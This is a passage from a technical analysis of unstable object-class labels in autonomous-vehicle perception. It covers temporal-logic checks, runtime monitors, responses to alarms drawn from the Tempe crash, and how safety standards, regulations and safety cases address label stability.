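- □ means "in this frame and every later one", and ◇ means "in this frame or some later one".
- ∀Id₁ means "for every object in the frame", and ∃Id₂ means "for at least one object in the frame".
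- C(Id₁) is the object's class, with 0 for an object that has none yet.
- @x stores the frame in which the program picked the object. C(Id₁) then refers to the class in that stored frame, so the formula can compare it with the class in a later frame.
- τ − x is the time in seconds since the stored frame, and F − x is the number of frames since then.
- ∧ means "and". P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", and is false only if P is true and Q is false.

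Part A requires an object without a class to get one within a second. Part B requires an object that has a class to have the same class whenever it appears again.

Suppose a tracker follows a pedestrian as object 7 for five frames, 0.1 seconds apart.

| Frame | Class of object 7 | What the formula requires of later frames | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A class within one second, and in every frame after that | True |
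| 1 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | False, because of frame 3 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | False, because of frame 3 |
| 3 | Bicycle | Bicycle | False, because of frame 4 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | Nothing, because the recording ends | True |

The first □ requires a true result in every frame, so the whole formula is false. It would also be false if the label had changed a hundred times, so a developer still needs numerical measures of stability.

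Part A is stricter than the English requirement because it requires the object to be present, with a class, in every frame up to the end of the recording. A pedestrian who starts without a class, receives the right one and then walks out of view would violate part A. A developer can fix this by writing the inner condition as "if the object is present, it has a class", the same form as part B.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a looser version of the rule for detectors that can't meet it, such as requiring the right class in at least four frames out of five. Whether this is safe depends on the rest of the system. A label that is wrong in every fifth frame meets the looser rule but, at ten frames a second, changes four times a second. A tracker that can bridge two missed frames would keep the track. But a path predictor that discards history at every label change would never have more than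 four positions, so with the position errors assumed earlier, the standard error of a pedestrian's speed would never fall below 0.89 metres per second.

### Timed Quality Temporal Logic and the addition of boxes

Engineers have long used temporal logics to check signals such as a vehicle's speed. Those logics work with a fixed set of signals, while a detector's output may contain three objects in one frame and twelve in the next. Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 to handle such output. As Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) explain in *PerceMon*, a TQTL formula can range over all the objects in a frame and refer to each object's identity, class and confidence. TQTL's stored frame, written @x above, comes from an older logic.

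TQTL can express the label requirement, but not how boxes relate to each other in space. STPL treats each box as a set of points and adds operations for the intersection, union and area of these sets. One example rule requires a new car's box to overlap its original position by at least 10 percent of its area in each of the next three frames. An object that jumps across the image would break this rule. A developer can also use overlap to recognise the same object without relying on the tracker.

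### Results on recorded data

Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the label requirement on six consecutive frames from KITTI, using the output of a camera detector and identity numbers they assigned by hand. Object 2 violates the requirement because its label changes from cyclist to pedestrian in frame 2. The label changes three more times by frame 5. The overlaps in the table are the intersection over union of object 2's boxes in successive frames, calculated from the published box coordinates.

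| Frames | Label change of object 2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Cyclist to pedestrian | 0.76 |
| 2 to 3 | Pedestrian to cyclist | 0.79 |
| 3 to 4 | Cyclist to pedestrian | 0.43 |
| 4 to 5 | Pedestrian to cyclist | 0.49 |

In the first two rows, the box hardly moves while its label changes. In the other two, the number moves from one box to another, and neither box gets a new label. In frame 3 the detector outputs a large cyclist box with a smaller pedestrian box inside it, and in frame 4 only the smaller box remains. This box overlaps the smaller box from frame 3 by 0.82 but has the number that belonged to the cyclist box. Both boxes probably surround one person on a bicycle, so whether this counts as a label change depends on whether the system treats them as one object or two.

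The rule can also miss an identity error. Between frames 0 and 1, the number 3 moves from one pedestrian to another on the far right of the image. The rule does not flag this, because both have the label "pedestrian".

A separate rule limits how far an object's confidence may fall within two seconds. Object 2 violates it one frame before the first label change, when its confidence drops from 0.75 to 0.57. Falling confidence might warn of a label change, but this is a single case. The warning also comes only 0.04 seconds ahead, at the 25 frames a second that Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume.

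Their largest check covered all 21 KITTI tracking sequences and tested the annotations instead of a detector. The rule requires that if a confidently identified object disappears anywhere other than near the edge of the image, another object must have hidden it. They found inconsistent "largely occluded" annotations in 17 of the sequences. These annotations describe how much of an object is hidden, not its class, so the result doesn't measure how often labels change. Because reference data can contain such inconsistencies, a developer should check it before using it to judge a detector.

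### When the identity changes with the label

The label requirement assumes that each object keeps a unique number. A tracker with a strict class gate breaks this assumption when the label changes. In the five-frame example, such a tracker would give the bicycle detection in frame 3 a new number, say 8, and return to number 7 in frame 4. Object 7 would then be a pedestrian whenever it had a class, and object 8 would always be a bicycle. The formula would be true, even though the detector's output was the same as before and the tracker had split one person into two objects. Every track keeps a single class under a strict gate, so the requirement can't detect a change of class.

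Hekmatnejad and colleagues offer a substitute for identity numbers: compare an object with any later object whose box overlaps its own. However, their version also requires the two objects to have the same class, which would exclude every label change. For this purpose, a developer has to drop that condition. Comparing only neighbouring frames also keeps the rule from matching an object with others that later pass through the same place:

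□ ∀Id₁@x. ○ ∀Id₂. ((C(Id₁) > 0 ∧ overlap(Id₁, Id₂) ≥ 0.5) ⇒ C(Id₁) = C(Id₂))

Here ○ means "in the next frame, if there is one", and overlap is intersection over union. On the KITTI frames, this rule flags the first two changes in the table but not the last two. It also flags a pedestrian whose box overlaps a box labelled "car" by 0.65 in the next frame. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would also flag the last row of the table.

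The rule's result also depends on the frame rate. At ten frames a second, the successive boxes of the walking pedestrian in the earlier example overlap by 0.62. At two frames a second they don't overlap, so the rule compares nothing and returns true. In a crowd, the rule can wrongly return false if a cyclist moves into the place a pedestrian has just left. A view from above reduces this problem, because people at different distances often overlap in a camera image but not on the ground.

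A better method for annotated recordings is to match each detection to a reference box by overlap alone, as TETA does, and use the identity number the annotators gave that box. The rule then works across missed frames, and the tester can exempt correct label changes. A vehicle on the road has no reference boxes, so its monitor has to match detections by position or run a second tracker that ignores labels.

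Running the identity rule and the position rule together is useful because, if only the position rule fails, the tracker may have started a new identity when the label changed.

### Model assertions

Developers can also write such checks as ordinary code. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, use the term "model assertion" for a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for a suspected error, with zero meaning none. Their library can generate consistency checks from three things that the developer supplies:

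- a function that returns an identifier for each output
- a function that returns the attributes that should stay the same for that identifier, such as an object's class
- a time T, within which an object may appear or disappear only once.

If the class is one of the attributes, the library flags any object whose class changes and proposes its most common class as a correction. Two further checks use the time T: "flicker" for objects that vanish briefly and "appear" for objects that exist only briefly. For street video, Kang and colleagues give each new box an identifier and keep it while the box persists, so these checks also depend on matching boxes correctly between frames.

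Kang and colleagues measured that dependence for vehicles in a night-time street video by inspecting 50 random alarms from each check. The detector was wrong in 96 percent of the flicker alarms and 88 percent of the appear alarms. The rest came from mistakes in assigning identifiers. They did not measure precision for class changes, and precision doesn't show how many errors a check misses. The checks found errors that a confidence threshold would have missed, some with confidence scores at the 94th percentile of all boxes.

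Flagged frames are also useful for training. Kang and colleagues took a detector trained on still photographs and retrained it on 1,000 video frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker check. The library supplied the corrected boxes, without human labelling. On video from another day, mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 percent. In a separate experiment, where people labelled the frames, choosing them with three assertions took 40 percent fewer labels than choosing at random to reach a precision of 62 percent.

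These gains come from fixing missing boxes and other detection errors, so they may not apply to unstable class labels. Correcting a class by majority vote is also riskier, because an object's most frequent label can be wrong, and retraining would then reinforce the mistake.

### Checking during a drive

The STPL formula refers to future times, so a monitor can't confirm that an object has kept its class until the object has gone. It can still detect a violation immediately by storing each object's last class and comparing it with the new one. For the one-second limit on assigning a first class, however, a monitor may have to wait the full second before reporting a failure.

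*PerceMon* is a tool for evaluating rules of this kind as frames arrive. It uses an extension of TQTL with the same kind of box operations as STPL and stores only as many frames as a rule needs. Balakrishnan and colleagues connected it to a driving simulator, a camera detector and a tracker, and staged encounters such as a cyclist crossing a dark road. One of their two rules requires a confidently detected object to have existed in the previous frame, unless it is near the edge of the image. The other requires an object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30 percent. Neither rule concerns the object's class, so the experiment measures the computing resources monitoring needs, not its ability to detect label changes.

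| Average number of objects | Existence rule, time per frame | Overlap rule, time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

At ten frames a second, a monitor has 100 milliseconds per frame, so the longest of these times is negligible. But the times rose 27- to 39-fold between five and ten objects. For the 27 vehicles and pedestrians in an average nuScenes frame, either rule would take about 4 to 5 milliseconds if the time grew with the square of the number of objects, or 70 to 100 milliseconds if it kept growing as it did between five and ten objects. A developer would have to measure the time in busy scenes.

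Checking recordings can take longer still. On 200 frames with up to 24 objects each, the STPL software took 0.008 seconds to check a rule about single objects, 11 seconds for a rule that compares objects between frames, and 64 seconds for one that also compares their boxes across the whole recording. Doubling the number of frames roughly quadrupled the time for the second rule. A general-purpose logic is therefore best suited to trying out rules and searching recordings. In the vehicle, a short piece of dedicated code can check for label changes with one comparison per object per frame.

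### Responding to an alarm

An alarm shows that an object's label is unreliable but not which label is right, so the vehicle needs a response that is reasonable under every plausible label. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) make a related point about objects that belong to none of a detector's classes, advising that the response should not rely on a better estimate of the class.

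The path predictor could use a cautious default class, treating the object as a person who may enter the lane, whatever its latest label. It should still use the object's measured velocity, since the object may be a moving car.

Wider margins are another option. A false alarm then does little harm unless the road is too narrow to pass, but wider margins help little when a person is walking into the lane. At 1.4 metres per second, a pedestrian crosses an extra half metre of clearance in 0.36 seconds.

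Slowing down gains more time. In Tempe, the pedestrian's label changed from "vehicle" to "other" 5.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 102 metres away. Suppose a monitor had matched the radar and lidar detections, raised an alarm and made the SUV brake gently at 2 metres per second squared for 2.5 seconds. Its speed would have fallen from 19.9 to 14.9 metres per second, and its stopping distance under Uber's limits from 42 to 26 metres. After those 2.5 seconds, it would have had about 2.2 seconds left to decide on a full stop, compared with 0.5 seconds if it had kept its original speed.

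If every label change triggered the same response, the car would brake too often. In the Lyft recordings that Ivanovic and colleagues analysed, about 13 objects an hour changed from one known class to another. Including changes to and from "unknown" raises the figure to at least 109 an hour. If each object caused a separate 2.5 seconds of braking, the car would brake for more than four and a half minutes every hour. Drivers behind it would have to react each time, and passengers might come to distrust it. Developers may also weaken the response to reduce frequent false alarms, as Uber did when it added a one-second delay before emergency braking.

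Most of these alarms would probably concern objects that pose no danger. Ferreira and colleagues recommend using the system's hazard analysis to identify the situations in which a perception error matters. They cite research in which a missed obstacle was a threat only at certain speeds and distances. For label changes, a monitor could raise an alarm only when one of the object's recent labels leads to a predicted path that could cross the vehicle's path before the vehicle can stop. This filter has to use the object's full history, because otherwise the label change itself could suppress the alarm.

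A developer should also test the complete monitor on the vehicle's own data. According to Ferreira and colleagues, published evaluations of perception monitors use different methods and reach conflicting results. In one comparison, several monitors were unsatisfactory despite good results in their original papers.

### Wrong labels that never change

A detector fully meets the stability requirement if it labels every object as a vehicle. A tracker that keeps the first class it receives also meets it, which makes it easy to pass the check without improving the detector. If Uber's system had labelled the Tempe pedestrian as a vehicle throughout, a stability monitor would not have raised an alarm.

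Kang and colleagues encountered this limit when they checked human labels. A commercial labelling service had drawn 469 boxes on frames from the street video, and 32 had the wrong class. Checking whether each object had the same label in different frames caught only 4 of these errors. The other 28 may have been consistent from frame to frame, but the frames were a random sample, so some objects may have appeared in only one.

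Finding stable errors requires a second source of evidence. PercepGuard compares an object's motion with its class, but a person walking with a bicycle moves at a plausible speed for either a person or a bicycle. Kang and colleagues' check flags disagreement between lidar and camera boxes, and in 49 of 50 alarms at least one of the two detectors was wrong. The check compares only box positions, but a developer could extend it to labels. Even then, both detectors can agree on the wrong label if they learned from annotations that label a person pushing a bicycle as a bicycle.

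## What safety-case standards and regulators ask of perception

A monitor can check any label rule a developer writes, but the developer first has to discover that the vehicle needs it. Safety standards mostly set general duties to find how perception can fail, reduce the risk, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. These duties cover unstable labels even where a document doesn't mention them. The documents differ in how much they help a developer recognise the problem and write a testable requirement for it.

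### UL 4600

UL 4600 sets out the topics that a safety case for a self-driving vehicle must cover. UL, a US standards organisation, published the first edition in April 2020, the second on 15 March 2022 and the third, which is current, in March 2023. The third edition added examples for autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*.

The second edition changed the requirements for object tracking and sensors in Section 8, but the list of changes in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) doesn't describe them in detail. UL (2019) had allowed the public release of a voting draft almost identical to the first edition. That draft predates the tracking revision, so a developer who takes the tracking requirements from it may be using outdated wording.

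Each clause of the standard states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", topics for the developer to consider. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives their four grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. The scope of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) says that the lists are not exhaustive and that design teams are expected to add whatever is relevant to their vehicle and its operational design domain. A developer that knows its tracker has a class gate should therefore analyse what the gate does after a label change, even if no prompt element covers this.

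UL states that its standard, UL 4600, defines neither performance criteria nor acceptable levels of risk. One developer could report that its system changes each pedestrian's label every second, and another every hundred seconds, and both could conform if their arguments and evidence held up. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, was among the first members of the panel that approved the standard. "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it," he told Mobility Engineering Technology.

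UL 4600 assumes that the vehicle drives without human supervision, and it doesn't cover how much a supervising operator reduces or adds to risk. A safety case under the standard therefore can't excuse the loss of tracking history by arguing that an attentive operator would brake, which was the safeguard that failed in Tempe.

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, describes the review process. Experts within the development team assess the technical substance. An independent assessor, who may work for the same company, then mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessment report states how far the developer conforms to the standard but not what the safety case contains, and the developer doesn't have to publish the safety case. An outsider could therefore learn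 that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 without learning how often its object labels change or what happens to its tracks when they do.

The review continues after vehicles are on the road. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety company Edge Case Research, describe safety performance indicators, measurements that test whether the assumptions in a safety case hold in the field. If a developer assumes that the perception system keeps the same track for a pedestrian whose label changes, field data can show that this is false before anyone is hurt.

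### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Uber's path predictor ignored the Tempe pedestrian's earlier positions by design. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, in which a system has no fault but its design or performance isn't good enough for the situation. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard's model of cause and effect, which applies to a label change.

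1. **Functional insufficiency:** the detector has not learned a consistent class for a person pushing a bicycle.
2. **Triggering condition:** she turns, so that the wheels become prominent in the image.
3. **Output insufficiency:** her label changes from pedestrian to bicycle.
4. **Hazardous behaviour:** the tracker or predictor loses her history, and the car doesn't brake.

Abrecht and colleagues point out that different triggering conditions can produce the same faulty output but need different remedies. More training images of people with bicycles might prevent the label change above, but they would do little about one caused by a parked van hiding her legs or by the system switching from a camera's label to a lidar's. A developer who counts label changes without recording their causes therefore learns little about what to fix.

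Clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires the developer to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires monitoring in the field to check the estimate of that risk and to find new risks. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) describes how developers decide what is acceptable. They start from a general principle, for example that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, or that its benefits must outweigh any new risks. They then turn that principle into measurable targets for each class of scenario, to be met in simulation, on a test track or on the road. These could include a target for label stability, but the developer has to derive it.

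Abbaspour and colleagues, at the chip company Qualcomm, also warn that a component rated "quality management" (QM) under ISO 26262 can still cause the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers, though some teams assume it can't. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Low-risk combinations are rated QM, which brings no special safety requirements. In the paper's example, perception software wrongly decides that a car is on a road where the driver may take their hands off the wheel. The feature is rated QM because the driver remains responsible, but the error could cause severe injuries, so the developer still has to assess its residual risk. A classifier's hazards could be missed in the same way if a team rated it for use in a driver display and later let the path predictor use its labels.

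ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it complements the other two standards and applies whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model, especially if the model's behaviour could cause the risk. A detector whose labels feed a tracker meets that description.

Abrecht and colleagues, at the automotive supplier Bosch, write that their earlier work on "safety concerns" helped inspire the standard. They define a safety concern as a source of functional insufficiency in a neural network. They list 14, in four groups: the open world the vehicle drives in, the data, the characteristics of neural networks, and the way developers evaluate the networks.

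The list includes temporal instability under brittleness rather than as a separate item. Brittleness is the tendency of a network to change its output sharply after a small change of input that doesn't alter the meaning of the scene. The example over time is an object that the detector finds only sporadically or with widely varying confidence, which is described there as a problem for a tracker. In the general example of brittleness, a network labels a monkey as a person after someone pastes a guitar over the picture. The definition therefore covers label changes, but a developer who worked only from the example of sporadic detection might test only for missing boxes.

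Abrecht and colleagues have two other concerns that affect how to test for the problem. First, two networks can perform equally well on average and still have quite different weaknesses. For example, two detectors can make the same number of label errors in a different order. Second, evaluation may ignore safety. They recommend test sets built around the driving task, and cite one that selects relevant encounters with pedestrians and measures instability over consecutive predictions.

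They also suggest that combining sensors can reduce temporal instability. This can work if the sensors' errors differ. But in Tempe the system first lost the tracking history when it switched from a radar detection to a lidar one, so the step that combines the sensors needs the same tests as the detector.

### From a vehicle requirement to a perception requirement

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. It starts from the safety requirements for the learned component, so it helps with label stability only if someone has written a requirement for it. Molloy and McDermid (2022), also from York, say in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* that they know of no analysis method that helps to identify such safety requirements.

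Label stability can easily be omitted when requirements for perception components are derived from a requirement for the whole car. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research that started from the requirement that a car stop if a pedestrian is crossing. One of the component requirements derived from it was that the detector place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their actual position. A detector can meet that requirement in every frame while also changing a pedestrian's label in every frame. The limit also doesn't prevent large errors in the pedestrian's estimated speed after a reset. If one position is 50 centimetres too far back and the next, 0.1 seconds later, is 50 centimetres too far forward, a speed calculated from those two positions alone is wrong by 10 metres per second.

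Molloy and McDermid try to close the gap by adapting the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers developed for chemical plants. In a HAZOP, engineers apply a list of guidewords, such as "more", "less" and "late", to each flow in the plant to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. Molloy and McDermid apply the guidewords to the world model that perception passes to the decision-making software. They drop "before" and "after", reinterpret the rest and add "intermittent", which covers objects that are present in some images but not others, and cases where "classification changes from image to image".

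This is an explicit instruction to look for label changes. An entry in the study's table for the woman on the crosswalk might read as follows.

- **Parameter:** the class of a road user near the vehicle's path.
- **Guideword:** intermittent.
- **Deviation:** her label alternates between pedestrian and bicycle.
- **Hazard:** the car doesn't yield, because the predictor treats her as stationary.
- **Cause:** the detector's two class scores are almost equal, and the predictor discards positions recorded under another label.
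- **Derived safety requirement:** the system keeps her estimated velocity when her label changes.

An analyst must understand the tracker and predictor to fill in the last three entries. Molloy and McDermid use the Tempe crash to make this point. They recommend applying the method once the developer has chosen the sensors and an approach to machine learning. If the developer later changes the tracker, the same deviation may lead to a different hazard or to none.

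They also use the crash to illustrate the guideword "late", saying that the system identified the victim as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB's timeline contradicts this, since the system labelled her "bicycle" at that moment. The crash therefore also fits their guideword "other than", which covers incorrect classification.

Guidewords help analysts identify problems but not quantify them. Under Molloy and McDermid's approach, analysts may leave the consequences blank where a deviation does no harm. To keep the number of combinations manageable, Molloy and McDermid suggest modelling the system at an appropriate level of detail and noting when a guideword gives the same results as an earlier one.

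The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, offers a way to assign the resulting requirements to parts of the system. It groups its assurance objectives for autonomous systems into three levels (SCSC, 2022). The computation level deals mainly with preventing faults, the architecture level with tolerating them, and the platform level with what the whole vehicle should do. For an unstable label, the computation level would cover the detector's error rate, the architecture level would cover the tracker's ability to keep a velocity estimate when the label changes, and the platform level would cover the car's duty to yield.

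One architecture objective is that the system tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with its training inputs. This would apply to a detector trained without any examples of a person pushing a bicycle, but less obviously to one trained on thousands of them whose output still switches between two classes. The club expects users to provide evidence that they have met each objective, or to argue why a superficial treatment is enough. It does not yet consider the objectives "proven through use".

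### ISCaP and the missing label

Salay and colleagues go further and connect vehicle safety to perception errors by calculation. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. It divides this limit among hazardous situations, like a budget. For each situation, the probability of a crash is the product of three terms:

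exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the situation arises. The misperception rate is the probability that a dangerous sequence of errors occurs in that situation. The crash rate is the probability that the sequence then leads to a crash. The developer estimates the misperception rate separately for different viewing conditions, using single-frame error rates that an ordinary test can measure.

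In the case study, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres an hour. Its detector, PointPillars, processes ten frames of lidar data a second. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. Their tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive missed frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. They tested the detector on KITTI recordings and added a margin for sampling error at 99 percent confidence.

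| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured share of frames with a miss | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Share after adding the margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

The chance is about 0.0001 per approach when weighted by how common each type of scene is. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of it, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them. This is because the small sample of crowded frames required a larger margin. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured rate, the share of cars missed would have been about 5.9 percent after adding the margin, lower than in ordinary scenes. The calculation is therefore a reason for the developer to collect more data on crowds before redesigning anything.

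Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres and treat every sequence with 14 misses as a crash. At 40 kilometres an hour there are 80 approaches an hour, so their result corresponds to at most one crash in about 125 hours of driving. Crashing that often would be unacceptable, but the figure is an upper limit, so it shows only that the case study's evidence is not yet strong enough to support deployment.

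Salay and colleagues count only missed detections, not label changes, and assume that the system perceives everything else about the car ahead correctly once it has detected the car. But in a tracker with a class gate, a wrong label affects the existing track the same way a miss does. If wrong labels affect a further 5 percent of frames in ordinary scenes and no second track takes over, the share of failed frames rises from 6.7 to 11.7 percent. The chance of at least 14 failures becomes more than 300 times as high, rising from 0.0000115 to about 0.0037.

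The calculation also assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. In the extreme case where the detector misses 6.7 percent of cars throughout the approach and detects the rest in every frame, the chance of at least 14 misses is 0.067, nearly 6,000 times the published figure. Wrong labels in the Lyft recordings tended to last, so labeling errors may be closer to this extreme than to independence.

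The tracker's settings matter as much as the detector. With a track lifetime of two frames, as Weng and colleagues used on KITTI, seven misses could be enough. The same calculation for ordinary scenes then gives 7 percent. That figure overstates the danger, because most of the sequences counted contain scattered misses that would not end the track. But it shows that a safety case for a detector doesn't carry over to a vehicle with a different tracker.

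A developer could extend ISCaP to label changes, because the template leaves the definition of a dangerous sequence open. For a predictor like Uber's, a dangerous sequence might be a single label change in the half second before braking must begin. The hard part is linking these sequences to single-frame tests, because the same share of wrong frames can produce few label changes or many. The developer would therefore have to measure directly how often dangerous sequences occur, instead of calculating it from a frame-by-frame error rate.

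### Who reviews the argument under the law

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, the function that Molloy and McDermid use as their worked example. The manufacturer documents its safety concept, and an approval authority or its technical service audits the documents and tests the vehicle. Among other things, a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path at up to 5 kilometres an hour. The woman in the earlier examples moves at that upper speed, 1.4 metres per second. The regulation sets no limit on label changes or broken tracks, so a car whose detector changes her label ten times passes this test if it stops in time. Even if the detector keeps her label throughout, it might still fail to recognise someone pushing a bicycle.

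A general UN regulation on automated driving was still in draft in 2025. The draft would require the manufacturer to submit a safety case and the approval authority to assess it.

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk and set its own acceptance criteria, which the approval authority reviews. The regulation gives an indicative criterion of one death in ten million hours of operation, but this applies to the whole system. To derive a tolerable rate of history loss from it, a developer would need a breakdown like that of Salay and colleagues, with exposure and crash rates for each situation.

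Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles. It requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no numerical requirement for perception and leaves the technical detail to later regulations.

Under US federal law, by contrast, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no agency approves a design before sale. A 2021 federal order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but if a pedestrian's track resets without a collision, the reset would not normally appear in those reports. California also requires permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars on public roads, and its utilities regulator decides whether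 those cars may carry paying passengers.

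## The evidence on label stability a safety case should contain

The standards and regulations above leave it to the developer to argue that unstable labels won't make a vehicle dangerous. This argument is easiest to make for one hazard at a time. The hazard here is that the vehicle fails to yield to a person crossing its path because label changes removed her history. The developer has to show that this failure is acceptably rare within the operational design domain (ODD), and can divide the claim into four parts.

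- **Stability:** for people who may enter the vehicle's path, label changes are rare and wrong labels are short in the seconds before braking must begin.
- **Retention:** when a label does change, the tracker and path predictor keep the person's earlier positions and velocity.
- **Safe planning:** if the system loses her history anyway, the vehicle still yields.
- **Detection in service:** if any of the other claims is false, data from the fleet will reveal it early.

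None of the standards above prescribes these four claims. They are a synthesis of the accident reports, algorithm analyses and experiments already described.

The claims work as successive defences, so a detector with unstable labels may be acceptable if the tracker reliably keeps each object's history. But the developer can't measure each failure rate separately and multiply them, because the same conditions can make more than one failure more likely. A pedestrian half hidden at night, for example, is more likely to have an unstable label and also leaves the planner less time to react. The planning tests therefore have to use the kinds of encounter in which the system loses an object's history.

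According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), developers can no longer justify a release just by collecting the documents that standards ask for. They also have to argue how the evidence contributes to safety. Many developers draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that the notation gives limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) treats the soundness of the argument as a separate subject, alongside the product, the development process, compliance and context.

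Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, has published the most detailed account of how a developer approves a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria. Several include methods that suit an argument about label stability, though none is named for perception or labels.

| Claim | Evidence | Origin of the method |
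|---|---|---|
| Stability | Results by class pair, distance, lighting and occlusion | Salay and colleagues divide results by viewing condition; the class pairs are part of the synthesis |
| Retention | A list of every step that uses a label; forced label changes; runs with history kept and discarded | Synthesis |
| Safe planning | Closed-loop simulation after a forced loss of history | Salay and colleagues propose injecting perception errors |
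| Detection in service | Monitor records, regression tests and phased release | Favarò and colleagues; ISO 21448 also requires field monitoring |

### Every step that uses a label

Evidence for retention begins with a design description that lists every place where a label permits, blocks or resets something. An entry for Autoware's table of permitted pairings might read as follows.

- **Label change:** pedestrian to car.
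- **Effect:** the new detection can't join the pedestrian's track.
- **Loss:** her identity and velocity, if the wrong label outlasts the track lifetime of 1.0 second.
- **Recovery:** five new positions before the standard error of her speed falls to 0.63 metres per second, under the position errors assumed earlier.
- **Test:** force the change for 1 to 12 frames, at ten frames a second.

Engineers can find most of these places by searching the source code and settings files for every use of the label. For a learned tracker, they can replay a recording with the labels shuffled and everything else unchanged, so that any difference in the tracks comes from the labels.

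Under Waymo's System Safety criterion, analysts look for component-level causes of each hazard, including design limitations and gaps in the specification. They estimate each cause's risk from its probability and the worst plausible harm, and track the percentage of planned analyses they have finished. That percentage means little if the plan omits a class gate, so the reviewer should ask how the developer compiled its list of class gates.

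### Stability results for the people who matter

Most objects that a vehicle observes never come near its path. *Determining Spatial Relevancy of Objects for Improved Development of Multi-Object Tracking* (Hammod, 2023) describes a filter that selects the objects a vehicle could interact with, developed on data from the self-driving company Argo AI. In preliminary results, the filter kept about 11 percent of observed objects, so a label-change rate pooled across all objects would mostly reflect the other 89 percent.

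The filter needs reference data for each person's class and speed. If it used the vehicle's own output, a pedestrian whose velocity had just reset to zero could appear irrelevant, and the filter would remove the failure the test is meant to find.

The developer should then report results for each pair of labels, because a change from "pedestrian" to "bicycle" may be harmless in a tracker that ends the track when "pedestrian" changes to "car". The developer should also report results separately by distance, lighting and occlusion. The table uses invented figures to show how Salay and colleagues' weighting by viewing condition could be applied to history loss.

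| Condition | Share of encounters | History loss per encounter | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0.02% | 0.018% |
| Night, in plain view | 8% | 0.5% | 0.040% |
| Night, partly hidden | 2% | 5% | 0.100% |
| All | 100% | – | 0.158% |

The rarest condition accounts for 63 percent of the losses. If the vehicle moved to a city where 6 percent of encounters were at night and partly hidden, and daylight encounters fell to 86 percent, the overall loss rate would rise to 0.357 percent with the same software.

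The developer's choice of encounters matters as much. In UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala says engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, although about 18 percent of US pedestrian deaths occur on freeways and highways. A test set drawn only from crosswalks would leave out pedestrians who cross elsewhere, as Uber did before the Tempe crash.

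### Forced label changes

Natural label changes may be too rare to test retention thoroughly, so the developer should also introduce changes artificially. In recorded or simulated encounters, a test program between the detector and the tracker replaces one person's label for a chosen period. The tester varies the new label, how long it lasts and when it starts.

The durations tested should fall on both sides of every limit in the tracker, which for the KITTI settings described earlier includes every duration from one to five frames. The start of the label change should move by one frame between tests. If a predictor needs half a second of new positions, only a change in the last half second before the braking deadline leaves it with too few. A tester who tried one start per second would miss that interval half the time.

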